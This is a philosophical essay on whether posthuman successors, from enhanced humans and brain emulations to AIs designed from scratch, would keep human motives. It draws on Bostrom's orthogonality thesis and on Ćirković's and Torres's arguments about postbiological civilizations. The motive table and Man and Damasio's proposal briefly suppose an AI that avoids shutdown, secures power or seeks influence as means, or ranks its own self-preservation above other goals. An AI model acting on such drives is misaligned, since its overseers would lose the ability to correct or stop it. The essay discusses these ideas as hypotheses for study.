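# How far a posthuman successor would keep human form, mind and motives

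## What a successor can share with us, and in what sense it must

A posthuman is a possible descendant of present-day humans whose basic capacities so far exceed ours that it no longer clearly counts as human by present standards. Ćirković (2008) uses the word this way in *Against the Empire*, without implying praise or blame. Critical theorists use the word differently, to challenge the belief that humans have one fixed nature. "Successor" is a wider term for any mind that comes after present humans through their technology, whether copied from a brain, trained or designed. It need not be cleverer than we are. A successor's progenitor is the person or species it derives from.

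A mind or a civilization is postbiological when it no longer runs on evolved biology or reproduces through it. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome basic human limits. Ćirković says most of them expect posthuman civilization to be largely or wholly postbiological, and gives uploaded minds, robots and a single hive mind as examples. An uploaded mind, or emulation, is a program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to think and act as that brain would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

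The posthuman successors that writers have proposed do not fit well on a single scale from human to wholly alien, though people tend to picture such a scale when they ask whether these beings would still be like us.

### Early accounts of what would become of human desire

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined people living in ordinary bodies for sixty to a hundred and twenty years before surgeons moved their brains into short rigid cylinders with artificial senses and limbs. He thought desire would change its objects but not die out. He expected the sexual instincts to become unrecognisable, but he assumed a "principle of psychological conservation" that would stop anyone from suppressing them altogether, and he guessed that some of their force would pass into research and much more into art. His only ground was that nobody had yet managed to suppress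 them, which is weak evidence about how a brain would behave outside an ordinary body. *The Man of the Future*, a newspaper notice in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, went further than Bernal and had science suppressing most of man's present desires and appetites.

Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930), which follows future human species over some two billion years, explores a much greater loss. Scientists of one species grow a human ovum into a brain that fills a turret forty feet across. This "great brain" has no normal instinctive responses left except curiosity and constructiveness. It feels no fear, anger, tenderness or lust. It makes some ten thousand others of its kind, and after three thousand years of successful research they stall. They conclude that their real weakness is a limited insight into values, which comes from having too little body and too little of the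 lower brain. So they design a new species, the Fifth Men, who have anger, fear, humour, tenderness and sexual passion, all under control. The Fifth Men keep the old human aims but increasingly subordinate them to new ones. None of this is evidence, but it is an unusually thorough account of what might follow if a mind kept one or two human motives and lost the rest. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Stapledon acknowledged the influence of Bernal's book in the preface to *Star Maker* (1937).

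By 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec published *Mind Children*, the imagined successor had become a computer program. In *After Life* (Moravec 1989), an article he adapted from the book, a robot surgeon replaces a conscious patient's brain with a simulation, layer by layer. The patient wakes in a new machine with the old personality and soon starts to alter it. Moravec also foresaw heirs that had never been human, and in the book he described the human race as "usurped by its own artificial progeny". The publisher's description of his later book *Robot*, reprinted by AbeBooks, is clearer than *Mind Children* about what those heirs would want. In that description, the machines learn our skills and come to "share our goals and values".

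### Four kinds of resemblance

A successor can resemble us in bodily form, meaning its shape, senses and physical needs. It can think like us, meaning that it perceives, remembers and reasons in similar ways and at a similar speed. It can have our motives. It can also descend from us through genes, culture or a technical process such as copying a brain.

A successor could share almost any combination of our ancestry, form, mind and motives. Stapledon's great brain descends from a human ovum and thinks with human nerve cells, yet it shares almost none of our motives. Bernal's cylinder houses an ordinary brain but keeps almost nothing of the human form. A being with no human ancestry might want much of what we want. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that an intelligent alien would presumably have evolved, so it would not be very surprising if it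 cared about food, injury, predators and its offspring, or, if it came from a social species, about loyalty and free-riders. Moravec's intelligent robot acts as a human would, in his words "however inhuman it may be in physical or mental detail".

So there are at least four scales here, with no obvious way to combine them. We can't say whether the great brain is more or less human than a friendly alien until we decide how much weight to give ancestry relative to affection. Our intuitions about distance on the scales for thinking and motives are also unreliable. Bostrom gives the example of Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher, and Benny Hill, a television comedian. Their personalities seem vastly different because we only compare humans with humans, but their brains are nearly identical and they are close together in the space of all possible minds.

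Five cases, labelled A to E, cover most of the successors that people discuss.

| Case | Bodily form | Way of thinking | Motives | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Enhanced biological human | Human, with alterations | Human, with greater powers | Mostly human | By birth |
| B. Faithful emulation with a human-like virtual body | Human, but simulated | Human | Human, if the copy is accurate | Copy of one person |
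| C. Emulation, sped up, copied and edited | Any or none | Human at the start | Human at the start, then open to editing | Copy of one person, in many branches |
| D. Artificial mind trained on human records | Any or none | Human-like in much of its output, not in its machinery | Disputed | Cultural |
| E. Artificial mind designed from scratch, with a goal no human has | Any or none | Whatever its designers can build | No final goal in common | Technical only |

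The entries under "Motives" are starting assumptions, all open to argument. Some cases also fall in between. Moravec's *Dualism Through Reductionism* proposes a portable computer that its owner wears for most of a lifetime. It starts with "the universals of human mentality" and the owner's genetic makeup, watches and listens until it can predict the owner's every response, and takes over in a mechanical body when the owner dies. The device belongs with B in purpose, since it is meant to carry on one particular person, but its method is closer to D, because it learns from what a person does, without a brain scan.

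### Why intelligence does not settle motive

Bostrom's paper is the standard argument that the scales for thinking and for motives are separate, so a mind could be very clever without wanting roughly what wise humans want. The argument depends on a distinction between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants only as a means. Most people want to stay alive partly for its own sake, so for them survival is a final goal. Stapledon's great brain feels no fear, but it acts with "cold caution" when something threatens to damage it and hold up its research. It behaves as we do in danger but from a different motive, and anyone who judges a successor only by its behaviour could easily confuse the two motives.

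Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a mind's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and here it means that the two can vary independently, like positions on the two axes of a graph. His examples for case E are a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and one that aims to make as many paperclips as possible. Either could be extremely intelligent, because he defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and that skill can serve any end.

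He qualifies the thesis. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold complicated motives. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. And the thesis is about what is logically possible, so it does not show that engineers could easily give a machine the goal they chose.

Bostrom argues that even if there are facts about what is good, a highly intelligent mind might not act on them. David Hume's view that belief without desire never leads to action would be enough to show this, but Bostrom does not want to rely on it. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might be superb at planning but lack the faculty for grasping moral facts. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational,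 and perhaps he is, but he could still be an excellent planner.

The reply succeeds largely because Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly, as planning skill. This is reasonable, since planning skill is what makes a mind powerful, and the reply does show that case E is possible. It does not show that E is likely, or how many of the minds people would really build would plan very well but lack any moral understanding. Bostrom did think in 2012 that a mind with a simple goal would be easier to create than one with human-like values, but he seems to have had in mind goals that programmers set. Case D acquires its dispositions by learning from human records, and the thesis does not address what it would learn.

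### Three meanings of "must"

The claim that a successor must resemble us can be a prediction that it will, given how people would make it. It can also be a condition of identity, so that a mind without the resemblance would not be me or, if the claim is about the species, would not be us. Or it can be a condition of value, so that a future without the resemblance would not be worth having. Supporting the prediction requires evidence about brains, training and competition, but that evidence cannot prove either of the other claims.

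Writers often confuse questions of prediction, value and identity. Bernal opened his book by complaining that human reason has never learnt to separate "the future of desire and the future of fate", which is the difference between value and prediction. Identity comes up near the end, where he imagines scientists who have remade themselves and left for space. He writes that one could call them a new species that has left humanity behind, or say that "the humanity that counts" has changed as a whole and a remnant has stayed on Earth. Both descriptions fit the same predicted events, so we can't use the prediction to choose between them.

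The three claims are easiest to tell apart in case C. Suppose a computer holds an accurate copy of one person and runs it a thousand times faster than a brain. Each second outside then lasts about seventeen minutes for that person, so waiting for anything in the physical world becomes very dull. Moravec therefore expects that one of the first changes the person will want is to delay the onset of boredom beyond the range of even the most extreme intellectuals. He expects larger memories next, then copies that have their own adventures and later merge their memories with one another and with other people's, until "concepts of life, death, and identity will lose their present meaning".

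Moravec predicts that a successor's resemblance to us will fade. In another essay, quoted by the economist Robin Hanson (2000) on a mailing list, he wrote that survival in the long run "requires change in directions not of your own choosing". He also seems to accept that identity fades along with the resemblance, since he added that an immortal can keep up only "a limited continuity over the short run" and that ordinary death differs from this mainly in being abrupt. Yet he looks forward to the whole process and rejects the claim that a successor must resemble us to be valuable. Replying on the same list, the programmer Hal Finney (2000), in *Re: Moravec article available*, disputed only the prediction. He argued that some species on Earth have barely changed in hundreds of millions of years, so competition does not force everything to adapt at the same rate.

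The reverse combination is just as coherent. Someone might hold that C remains the same person through any number of small edits, as an adult is the same person as the child, and still think that certain edits would ruin C's life. Much depends on which motive the edit removes. Few people would say that a man had died because he no longer bored easily, and many would call the change an improvement. If he edited out his affection for his children, the argument that he is still the same man would be about as strong, since this too changes only one trait, but hardly anyone would call the result a future worth having. People who take this view and doubt that affection would last unaided have a reason to restrict what emulations may edit. Those who share the view but expect affection to last anyway have much less reason to interfere.

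## What an inherited motive is, and which ones need a body

An inherited motive is one that a successor has because its progenitor had it. An emulation that misses its mother's cooking has inherited a motive, but a sand-counting machine that guards its power supply only so that it can keep counting has not. Whether a successor can inherit a motive depends on what produces it, which biologists explain in two ways.

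### Function and mechanism

In 1961 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr used bird migration to distinguish two kinds of cause. Scientific American's *The New Meanings of How and Why in Biology?* explains that "how" questions are about proximate causes, such as how a bird's brain navigates, and "why" questions are about ultimate causes, meaning how the habit evolved. Shortening days alter a bird's hormones, and this mechanism sends it south. The habit spread because birds that flew south left more young than birds that stayed, and that advantage is its function.

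Two years later the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen proposed four questions about any behaviour: how it works, how it develops in the individual, how it arose in the history of the species, and how it helps the animal survive (Boise State University, *Tinbergen's Four Questions*). *Mayr and Tinbergen* (2020) argues that these do not line up neatly with Mayr's two causes, although textbooks often treat them as each cause split in two. Development is worth considering separately for successors, because an emulation of an adult would have the adult's mechanisms without having developed them, while a mind built from scratch would need some substitute for a childhood.

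In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argue that past selection, not present conditions, explains why organisms have the design they have. That design still produces useful behaviour only where the present resembles the past in relevant ways. On this view organisms execute adaptations rather than pursue fitness, so a person can want a second slice of cake without wanting more descendants.

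Contraception is the plainest example of a motive outlasting its function, because people who use it still desire sex even when it doesn't lead to reproduction. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, points out that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate all the sperm he could to sperm banks, and a woman who wanted the same would donate eggs. Few people do this, because few have any great desire for reproductive success in the abstract. They want sex, and many want children to bring up.

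In surroundings like those of our ancestors, we can describe an organism as either executing adaptations or maximising its fitness, much as we can describe a chess program as either executing instructions or maximising its chances of winning. The choice matters once the surroundings change, because a creature that really pursued fitness would have no use for the contraceptive pill, and humans invented it. A successor would probably live in surroundings much stranger than a modern city. A motive can therefore lose its function without fading in the individual who has it, and any assessment of Ćirković's claim that biological motives become irrelevant to postbiological beings has to account for this.

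### Four questions to ask of any motive

We can ask whether any motive in a successor still has its function, its mechanism and something to trigger it, and whether the successor can still satisfy it. When a couple uses contraception, sexual desire no longer serves its function of reproduction, but its mechanism and triggers remain and the couple can still satisfy it.

Whether the successor has the motive depends on whether the mechanism survives. If nothing triggers the mechanism, the motive lies dormant, like a fear of snakes in someone who never meets one. If something triggers it and nothing can satisfy it, the successor suffers. An emulation that grew hungry in a world without food would be worse off than one that had lost hunger. The function matters least to the individual, though it may affect what its descendants are like.

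The table applies these questions to case B, the faithful emulation, and to case E, the machine designed from scratch. The entries are inferences from how the motives work in people.

| Motive | B: does its function remain? | B: does its mechanism remain? | B: what triggers it? | B: can the emulation satisfy it? | E: the nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | No, since eating doesn't power the computer | Only if the program includes signals from gut, fat and blood | A virtual stomach that empties | Yes, with virtual food that produces fullness | Securing electricity as a means |
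| Pain avoidance | Only if damage to the virtual body matters | In the brain, yes; the program must supply the nerve signals | Simulated injury | Yes, and the operators can also turn the signal off | A damage sensor, if designers add one |
| Fear of death | Partly, since it guards against deletion | In the brain, yes; the racing heart needs simulating | The threat of deletion | Better than in a human, with backup copies | Avoiding shutdown as a means |
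| Sexual desire | No, since emulations multiply by copying | Only if the program includes the effects of hormones | Other people, images, memories | Yes, given a partner and a suitable virtual body | None |
| Parental care | Partly, if it still has children to help | Mostly, with some dependence on hormones | Its children, or anything childlike | In part; it can advise a living child but not hold one | None, unless designers choose it as a goal |
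| Status | Partly, since allies and resources still help | Mostly | Any society of rivals | As in humans, for some and at others' expense | Seeking influence as a means |
| Curiosity | Yes | Mostly | Anything unexplained | Yes | Gathering information as a means |

Case E lacks the human mechanism in every row, so it inherits none of the motives. At most, it would do similar things for its own purposes. In case B, most of the doubtful entries are under mechanism. Hunger and sexual desire rely heavily on signals that begin outside the brain, while curiosity seems to rely on them much less. Some scientists think this division understates how much curiosity depends on the body, because in their view all motivation begins there.

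### Motivation as the regulation of a body

Homeostasis is the regulation that keeps temperature, blood sugar and other bodily quantities within survivable limits. Hunger serves it, and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argues that emotions in general do too. *Emotional activation in a cognitive behavioral setting* summarizes his view that the body conveys its current state to the brain, and that the resulting patterns of neural activity are our emotions. On this view, the purpose of emotions is to make us behave in ways that maintain homeostasis.

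Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, apply this to engineering. Designers usually treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without specifying whose goals they are. Man and Damasio think an intelligent agent should, like living things, have its own goal of self-preservation, which ranks above its other goals. A machine with a process resembling homeostasis might acquire a source of motivation and a way of judging its own behaviour similar to feeling. To notice threats, it would need to sense its own internal state, as Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains, and soft robotics could provide the raw material for this.

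If this is right, a mind running on an ordinary computer may have nothing at stake and so no wants of its own. But the proposal also implies that the regulated body doesn't have to be human or alive. Designers could give case E such a body, and it would then care about staying intact but might share no other motive with us.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, takes a stronger position, though about consciousness rather than motivation. He doubts that computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories but more plausible as AI becomes more brain-like or life-like. If he is right, an emulation could behave exactly like a hungry person without feeling hunger.

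The usual reply is that a program could simulate the regulating signals along with the brain. In the summary on Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, Seth argues that some neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to include metabolism too. A defender of emulation can accept this and simulate metabolism as well, since Seth's point makes the task bigger but doesn't show that it is impossible. The philosopher Johannes Kleiner similarly argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth, that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems.

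People who doubt the reply often say that a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* answered that a simulated calculator really does add. Hunger is like both the hurricane and the calculator. Simulated digestion feeds no one, but hunger is also a control signal, and that signal still functions if a falling blood-sugar value sends an emulation to its virtual kitchen. So the reply works well for motives considered as causes of behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether anyone feels them.

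Simulating a body also doesn't restore the danger that hunger protects against. A person dies if their blood sugar falls far enough, but an operator could hold an emulation's simulated blood sugar at a healthy level forever. The only consequence would be that the emulation never felt hungry.

### What happens in people when the signal changes

Nobody can test these claims on an emulation, but medicine often changes a bodily signal and leaves the rest of the person largely alone. Doctors treat some prostate cancers by suppressing testosterone, which is called androgen deprivation. A 2021 meta-analysis of nine studies, by Corona and colleagues, found that the treatment raised the risk of reduced libido almost sixfold and the risk of erectile dysfunction threefold, as reported in *Impact of neoadjuvant relugolix on patient-reported sexual function and bother*. *Androgen Deprivation Therapy Toxicity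 and Management for Men Receiving Radiation Therapy* reports that men often lose desire within the first few months and that up to 73% stop having sex after starting treatment.

These men keep their memories and their partners, and they have had no brain surgery. Their age and their cancer could account for some of the lost desire, but probably not for a change this large and this prompt. The hormone isn't the only influence on desire, either. *The effectiveness of lifestyle interventions to reduce side effects* reviews attempts to preserve desire during treatment. In one exercise trial, the men who exercised kept a major interest in sex, though results across the exercise trials conflict. In another study, couples who attended an education session kept up sexual activity better than others, although the men's libido did not improve. Presumably they had other reasons, such as affection, so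 behaviour can outlast the motive that usually produces it.

Doctors can often treat the erectile dysfunction caused by androgen deprivation therapy, but *Adverse Effects of Androgen Deprivation Therapy for Prostate Cancer* reports that men who have lost their libido often have little motivation to seek treatment. Losing sexual desire seems to remove much of the wish to restore sexual function.

All this is good evidence that a brain's wiring alone does not keep sexual desire at its old strength. But it does little to show that desire needs a body, because these men lack a chemical, and a program might reproduce that chemical's effects on brain cells without simulating the glands that make it.

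A trial of semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, provides evidence about craving. The drug imitates GLP-1, a hormone made in the small intestine and parts of the brain. In *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 108 people in Copenhagen to weekly injections of semaglutide or salt water for 26 weeks. All had obesity, were seeking help for their drinking, and could have up to ten sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. They wore blindfolds and headphones playing music so that they wouldn't know which injection they were getting.

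The researchers counted heavy drinking days, defined as at least 60 grams of alcohol for a man or 48 for a woman. The share of such days fell by 41.1 percentage points on semaglutide and by 26.4 on placebo. After adjustment for participants' starting levels, the difference was 13.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 22.0). Craving fell by 9.2 points on a 30-point scale on semaglutide and by 6.1 on placebo. In the semaglutide group, 35% reported losing their appetite, against 15% of the placebo group, and average weight loss was 11.2 kg against 2.2 kg.

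So the drug had a real effect, but most of the improvement also occurred without it. It is also uncertain whether the drug acted on wanting. Nausea affected 57% of the semaglutide group and 7% of the placebo group, which could have put people off drinking and, despite the blindfolds, helped them work out which treatment they were getting. Singh and Das (2026), in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, list nausea, early fullness and weight loss as rival explanations. They also describe a 2026 trial of semaglutide tablets in which everyday craving fell, but the main outcome, craving provoked by alcohol cues in the laboratory, did not improve significantly.

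An earlier trial of exenatide, a related drug, suggests that this type of drug acts on the brain. Exenatide did not reduce heavy drinking overall, but *GLP-1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* reports that brain scans showed a weaker response to alcohol cues in the ventral striatum and septal area, which are involved in reward. Klausen and colleagues add that in animal studies these drugs reduce drinking only if they stimulate GLP-1 receptors in the brain. This supports the case for simulating the signals, because it suggests that a program could leave out the gut if it reproduced what happens at the receptors. The trials only tested adding to the signal, though. If GLP-1 normally restrains appetite, an emulation without any might be hungrier than the person it came from.

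High spinal injury interrupts nerve signals but leaves blood chemistry mostly intact. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) discusses an experiment in which Pistoia and colleagues compared people whose spinal cords were completely severed with healthy people. The injured group recognised emotion in faces normally but had difficulty assessing their own emotional responses to frightening and angry scenes. Other studies of spinal injury have found no clear change. *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation* describes the human results as mixed and reports little evidence that suppressing bodily feedback affects emotion.

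That paper's experiment, on animals that had learned to fear a signal, suggests that the body plays a limited role. Brain rhythms driven by breathing helped to keep the animals frozen, separately from whatever made them freeze. Studies of facial paralysis also suggest a limited role. *Applying Evolutionary Thinking to the Study of Emotion* reports that people with Möbius syndrome, which paralyses the face, experience emotions normally, and concludes that bodily feedback may intensify a feeling but does not seem necessary to start it.

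There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, objects that theories that derive emotion from bodily changes don't explain why we run away from some events and not others. Something has to evaluate a bear before the heart starts racing, and a copy of the brain would presumably include whatever does the evaluating.

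But a person with a severed spinal cord still has a body. The vagus nerve runs from the heart and gut to the brain without passing through the cord, and the blood still carries hormones. Almost everyone in these studies also had years of ordinary sensation before the injury. An emulation with no simulated body would lose the vagus nerve and the hormones too. The spinal studies suggest that fear can survive the loss of many of the body's nerve signals, while the prostate studies suggest that losing one hormone often ends sexual desire. Two different motives are too few to support a general rule, but it probably makes sense to simulate the body's chemistry first.

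### A copy of the wiring without the hormones

Suppose a laboratory copies the brain of a forty-year-old man called Tomas. The scan records what Bostrom says such a map would show: all the neurons, their connections, the strengths of those connections "and other relevant detail". The programmers copy the wiring perfectly but leave out hormones, which are part of the other relevant detail. How much else they could safely leave out depends on how detailed a copy of a brain has to be.

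Hormones alter how readily some neurons fire, and each simulated neuron needs a setting for how it responds to its inputs, so the programmers have to assume something about hormones. If they use the settings from the moment of the scan, they freeze Tomas's chemistry as it was then. He might stay somewhat hungry whatever he ate if he had skipped breakfast before the scan, or never be hungry again if he had just eaten. If they use settings for a brain without hormones, he would be more like the men on androgen deprivation, except that he would have lost every hormone.

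In the version with no hormones, Tomas wakes up with his memories, languages and opinions. He recognises his wife and still has whatever reasons he had for loving her. He remembers desiring her and could describe it accurately, but his brain signals for testosterone and no gland responds. His desire will probably be weak or absent, based on the evidence from prostate patients. When someone threatens to delete him, he understands the danger. His brain's fear circuits may well respond, since people with severed spinal cords still feel afraid, but without adrenaline the fear may pass sooner than it used to. He is probably about as curious as before. That is partly a guess, because a person with no hormones could not live, so nobody has studied curiosity in one.

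On the four questions, his sexual desire has lost its function, as it would in any emulation, but it still has its triggers, and a virtual body could give him the means to satisfy it. Only part of its mechanism is missing. A test of his memory or conversation would probably not reveal the missing part, so the laboratory could judge the copy faithful and be wrong about what he wants.

The programmers could repair him by adding a number for each hormone, making it rise and fall as the hormone does in a body, and working out how it affects each type of neuron. They wouldn't need a physical body for this, but they would need knowledge that a map of the wiring doesn't contain. They would also have to decide whether to ask him first. Like the patients who don't seek treatment, Tomas might not feel much need to have his desire back. If he refused, the mistake they were offering to correct would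 be part of the reason.

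## The argument that biological motives lapse without biology

Tomas lost his sexual desire because his programmers left out part of the machinery that produces it. The astronomer Milan Ćirković expects such motives to fade from postbiological minds for a more general reason, which is that natural selection produced them and those minds will have left natural selection behind. He made the argument in *Against the Empire*, a paper mainly about whether advanced civilizations, human or alien, would colonize the galaxy. In outline, it runs:

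1. Humans have drives to survive until they can breed, to have many healthy children, to protect infants, to favour relatives and to spread into new territory. These drives come from natural selection.
2. Natural selection does not act on postbiological minds, which have no genes to pass on.
3. So in postbiological minds these drives become "marginal, if not entirely extinct".
4. Humans have expanded and colonized largely because of these drives.
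5. So a postbiological civilization would have little reason to build an interstellar empire.

Ćirković considers other reasons for expansion. He thinks molecular nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule, would use resources so efficiently that nobody would need an empire for economic reasons. He also says, without much explanation, that religious fervour and a people's belief in its own moral superiority are unlikely to matter.

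Ćirković directs the argument at transhumanists, whom he accuses of contradicting themselves. Most of them accept an evolutionary account of human culture, in which biological drives help explain why people explored and conquered. Yet they expect posthumans to pursue the same Darwinian goals faster and on a larger scale, which he calls "just new means toward old ends". He contrasts them with the biologist Julian Huxley, whom he credits with coining the word "transhumanism". Huxley helped found modern evolutionary theory, but according to Ćirković he saw that natural selection would play no part in the transhumanist stage. The historian Arnold Toynbee wrote that we were entering a "metabiological" phase, and Ćirković suggests reading this as an intermediate stage in which some biological imperatives remain and others are muted.

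Ćirković's main illustration is Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), in which uploaded minds live in virtual cities. They can easily copy themselves, send the copies on journeys between galaxies and later merge with any willing copies. They have no genetic heritage to pass on, no biological relatives, no competing species and no environment dangerous enough to eliminate any of them. The plot includes a galactic catastrophe, but he sets it aside as a dramatic device that makes no astrophysical sense.

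The novel suits the third step better than the fifth. Ćirković himself says that Egan's uploads "are expanding freely", so they spread through space without any biological drive. He could answer that they expand in many different ways, without building an empire or needing to expand. In that case, losing biological drives changes why a civilization expands but doesn't necessarily stop it. Since Egan decided what his characters would want, the novel can show only that such a society is imaginable.

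### Knowledge in place of territory

Ćirković thinks postbiological minds would still have motives, and he proposes that the chief one might follow the Intelligence Principle of Steven J. Dick, a historian of science. Dick holds that maintaining, improving and perpetuating knowledge and intelligence is the "central driving force of cultural evolution", and that any intelligence that can be improved will be.

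Ćirković then describes two kinds of civilization. An "empire-state" spreads among the stars, drawing on the resources of an ever larger volume of space and increasing its population for as long as it can. A "city-state" stays at or near home and tries to use what it has as efficiently as possible, above all for computing. It might take material from nearby planetary systems, but it would bring that material home rather than settle there. He admits that both models are oversimplified and that real civilizations would be mixtures.

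Two physical considerations connect the Intelligence Principle with the city-state. One is delay. Signals travel no faster than light, so the parts of a very large civilization would take years or millennia to exchange thoughts, and growth beyond a certain size would make the whole less efficient. The other is heat. In an earlier paper, Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, use a standard limit on how much information a computer can process with a given amount of energy:

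I = E / (kT ln 2)

Here I is the number of bits, E the energy, T the temperature of the computer and k Boltzmann's constant. For a given amount of energy, halving the temperature doubles the number of bits, so a computer at 3 degrees above absolute zero could process a hundred times as many as one at 300 degrees, roughly room temperature. They therefore expect advanced civilizations to migrate towards the outer parts of the galaxy, where there is less starlight to warm their machines, and to stop where matter becomes too scarce. A civilization could migrate in this way without growing.

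Ćirković adds that minds would find a virtual world more appealing than a physical one because they could shape it without limit. He argues that they would still keep some interest in the world outside. A city-state would watch the galaxy closely with telescopes and tiny probes, much as the cities of ancient Greece kept agents and scouts abroad.

Human curiosity evolved too, so it is not obvious why it should survive when the other drives lapse. Ćirković and Bradbury assume the Intelligence Principle without deriving it. One could defend it on the grounds that knowledge is useful whatever a mind wants, but matter and energy are too, so this defence would favour the empire-state as much as the city-state. The point about delay doesn't rule out empires either. It limits the size of a civilization that wants to think as one, but a civilization could still send out colonies that think for themselves.

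### The absence of alien empires

Ćirković also draws evidence from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of alien civilizations although many should have had time to spread through the galaxy. He cites an estimate that the typical Earth-like planet in the Milky Way is about 1.8 billion years older than Earth. If civilizations usually became empires, we would expect to have noticed one by now, here or in a neighbouring galaxy. City-states would be much harder to see. Light or heat that escapes into space is wasted energy, so the most efficient civilizations would be close to invisible.

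But we would see the same empty sky if intelligent life were extremely rare or if catastrophes kept destroying it. Ćirković has also proposed elsewhere that too little time has passed for any galactic empire to form. He concedes that the astronomical argument "is not conclusive in itself" and that it gives the city-state only "weak probabilistic support", other things being equal. In his conclusions he goes further and says that the most plausible explanation is that very few paths of postbiological evolution lead to galactic empires, which is harder to defend. Even if we knew that aliens never built empires, we would not know whether they lacked the motive or decided that empires would take too many resources, and only a missing motive would support his claim about biological drives.

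### Whether a motive ends with its cause

The argument is most open to doubt in the move from its second step to its third. Natural selection can stop acting on a mind without undoing what it did to that mind's ancestors. A faithful emulation (case B) would have the mechanism behind each of its progenitor's motives, even if the motive no longer served its function.

This also weakens the charge that transhumanists contradict themselves. A transhumanist who agrees with Tooby and Cosmides that organisms execute adaptations rather than pursue fitness has good reason to expect evolved motives to outlast the natural selection that produced them, at least for a while.

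Ćirković's inference works much better for case E. Nobody would expect a machine designed to count sand to favour its relatives, because it has no mechanism for doing so. But the inference is weakest for uploads, which are his first example of a postbiological being and also populate his main illustration.

He could fill the gap by arguing that an unused motive might decay, as fish that live in dark caves tend to lose their eyes over many generations. But that process depends on copying errors that selection no longer removes, and a computer can copy a file without errors, so an upload's motives might decay far more slowly. He could also argue that uploads might delete the motives that no longer helped them. Some probably would, but the decision would depend on what they already wanted, and a mind that loves its children is unlikely to want to stop loving them.

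A third reading, that a motive can lie dormant when nothing triggers it, seems more promising. Much of Ćirković's description of Egan's society concerns triggers that are missing. If nobody can starve, and nobody has a rival for land or a threatened infant, the old drives may rarely affect what anyone does. On this reading he is wrong to say that the drives would disappear, since they would still be there if shortages returned, but he could be right about behaviour. This would not apply to every drive, because the desire for status has a trigger wherever minds can compare themselves with one another.

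In *The penalty of Adams*, a review essay about two critics of transhumanism, Ćirković (2026) distinguishes human extinction from transformation into a posthuman form that "will retain all human values", along with human knowledge and creativity, and add to them. Yet his 2008 list of drives that become marginal includes protecting infants, and parental love is surely a human value. He can hold both views if he divides what evolution gave us into values worth keeping and baggage we can drop. That division is reasonable, but if posthumans keep some evolved motives and lose others, something other than evolutionary origin determines which ones last.

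Ćirković's survey of human history raises a separate problem for the fourth step. He says colonial expansion has been the exception. City-states flourished in places such as Greece, India, Babylonia, medieval Italy and Mayan Mexico, while he counts no more than two dozen imperial powers from Assyria to the present-day United States. He calls his historical arguments "admittedly weakest", but adds that historical arguments for expansion are no stronger. If he is right about the history, people with the same evolved drives built both city-states like Florence and empires like Assyria. Human biology is evidently compatible with both, so we can't infer that leaving biology behind would lead a civilization to choose the city-state.

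### War between posthuman species

In 2018 Phil Torres, who writes about risks to human survival, predicted nearly the opposite in an article in the journal *Futures*. He was responding to Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which is to maximize the chance of an acceptable outcome for humanity, and to Bostrom's case for settling space quickly. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), Torres took his central idea from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes thought that without a powerful government people fight for scarce resources, for safety and for a reputation that deters attack. Torres argued that no government could keep the peace across interstellar distances, and concluded that for space colonization, "the longer the delay, the better".

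Torres set out the reasoning for a wider audience in Nautilus the same year. Colonists on different planets would diverge, partly through natural selection in new environments but much more by using technology to alter their bodies and brains. They would end up with different emotions, languages and ideologies, and would find it hard to judge one another's intentions. A central government could do little about this from so far away. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about eighty years to reach Gliese 581 d, which Torres gives as roughly twenty light-years away, and news of its safe arrival would take another twenty to come back. Deterrence would fail too, because with so many species, the victim of an attack might never find out who launched it.

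Ćirković (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, replies that Hobbes was describing the motives of biological humans. He asks what the "post" in "postbiological" would stand for if posthumans simply kept those motives. He calls the suppression of biological imperatives the "very essence" of postbiological evolution, not an accidental by-product. He is "reasonably certain" that posthumans will transcend aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards relatives, and expects postbiological civilizations to be more peaceful than biological ones.

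This makes the third step true by definition. In 2008 Ćirković used "postbiological" for uploads, robots and hive minds, which qualify because of what they are made of. In that sense, an upload who still feels territorial is a counterexample to his claim. If "postbiological" instead means having lost the old drives, the same upload is not a counterexample because it isn't postbiological. We would still have to find out whether any real successor would be postbiological in this second sense. Many of the colonists Torres describes would not qualify even in the first sense, because they are living creatures on planets and in spacecraft, heavily modified and still evolving. They are closest to case A.

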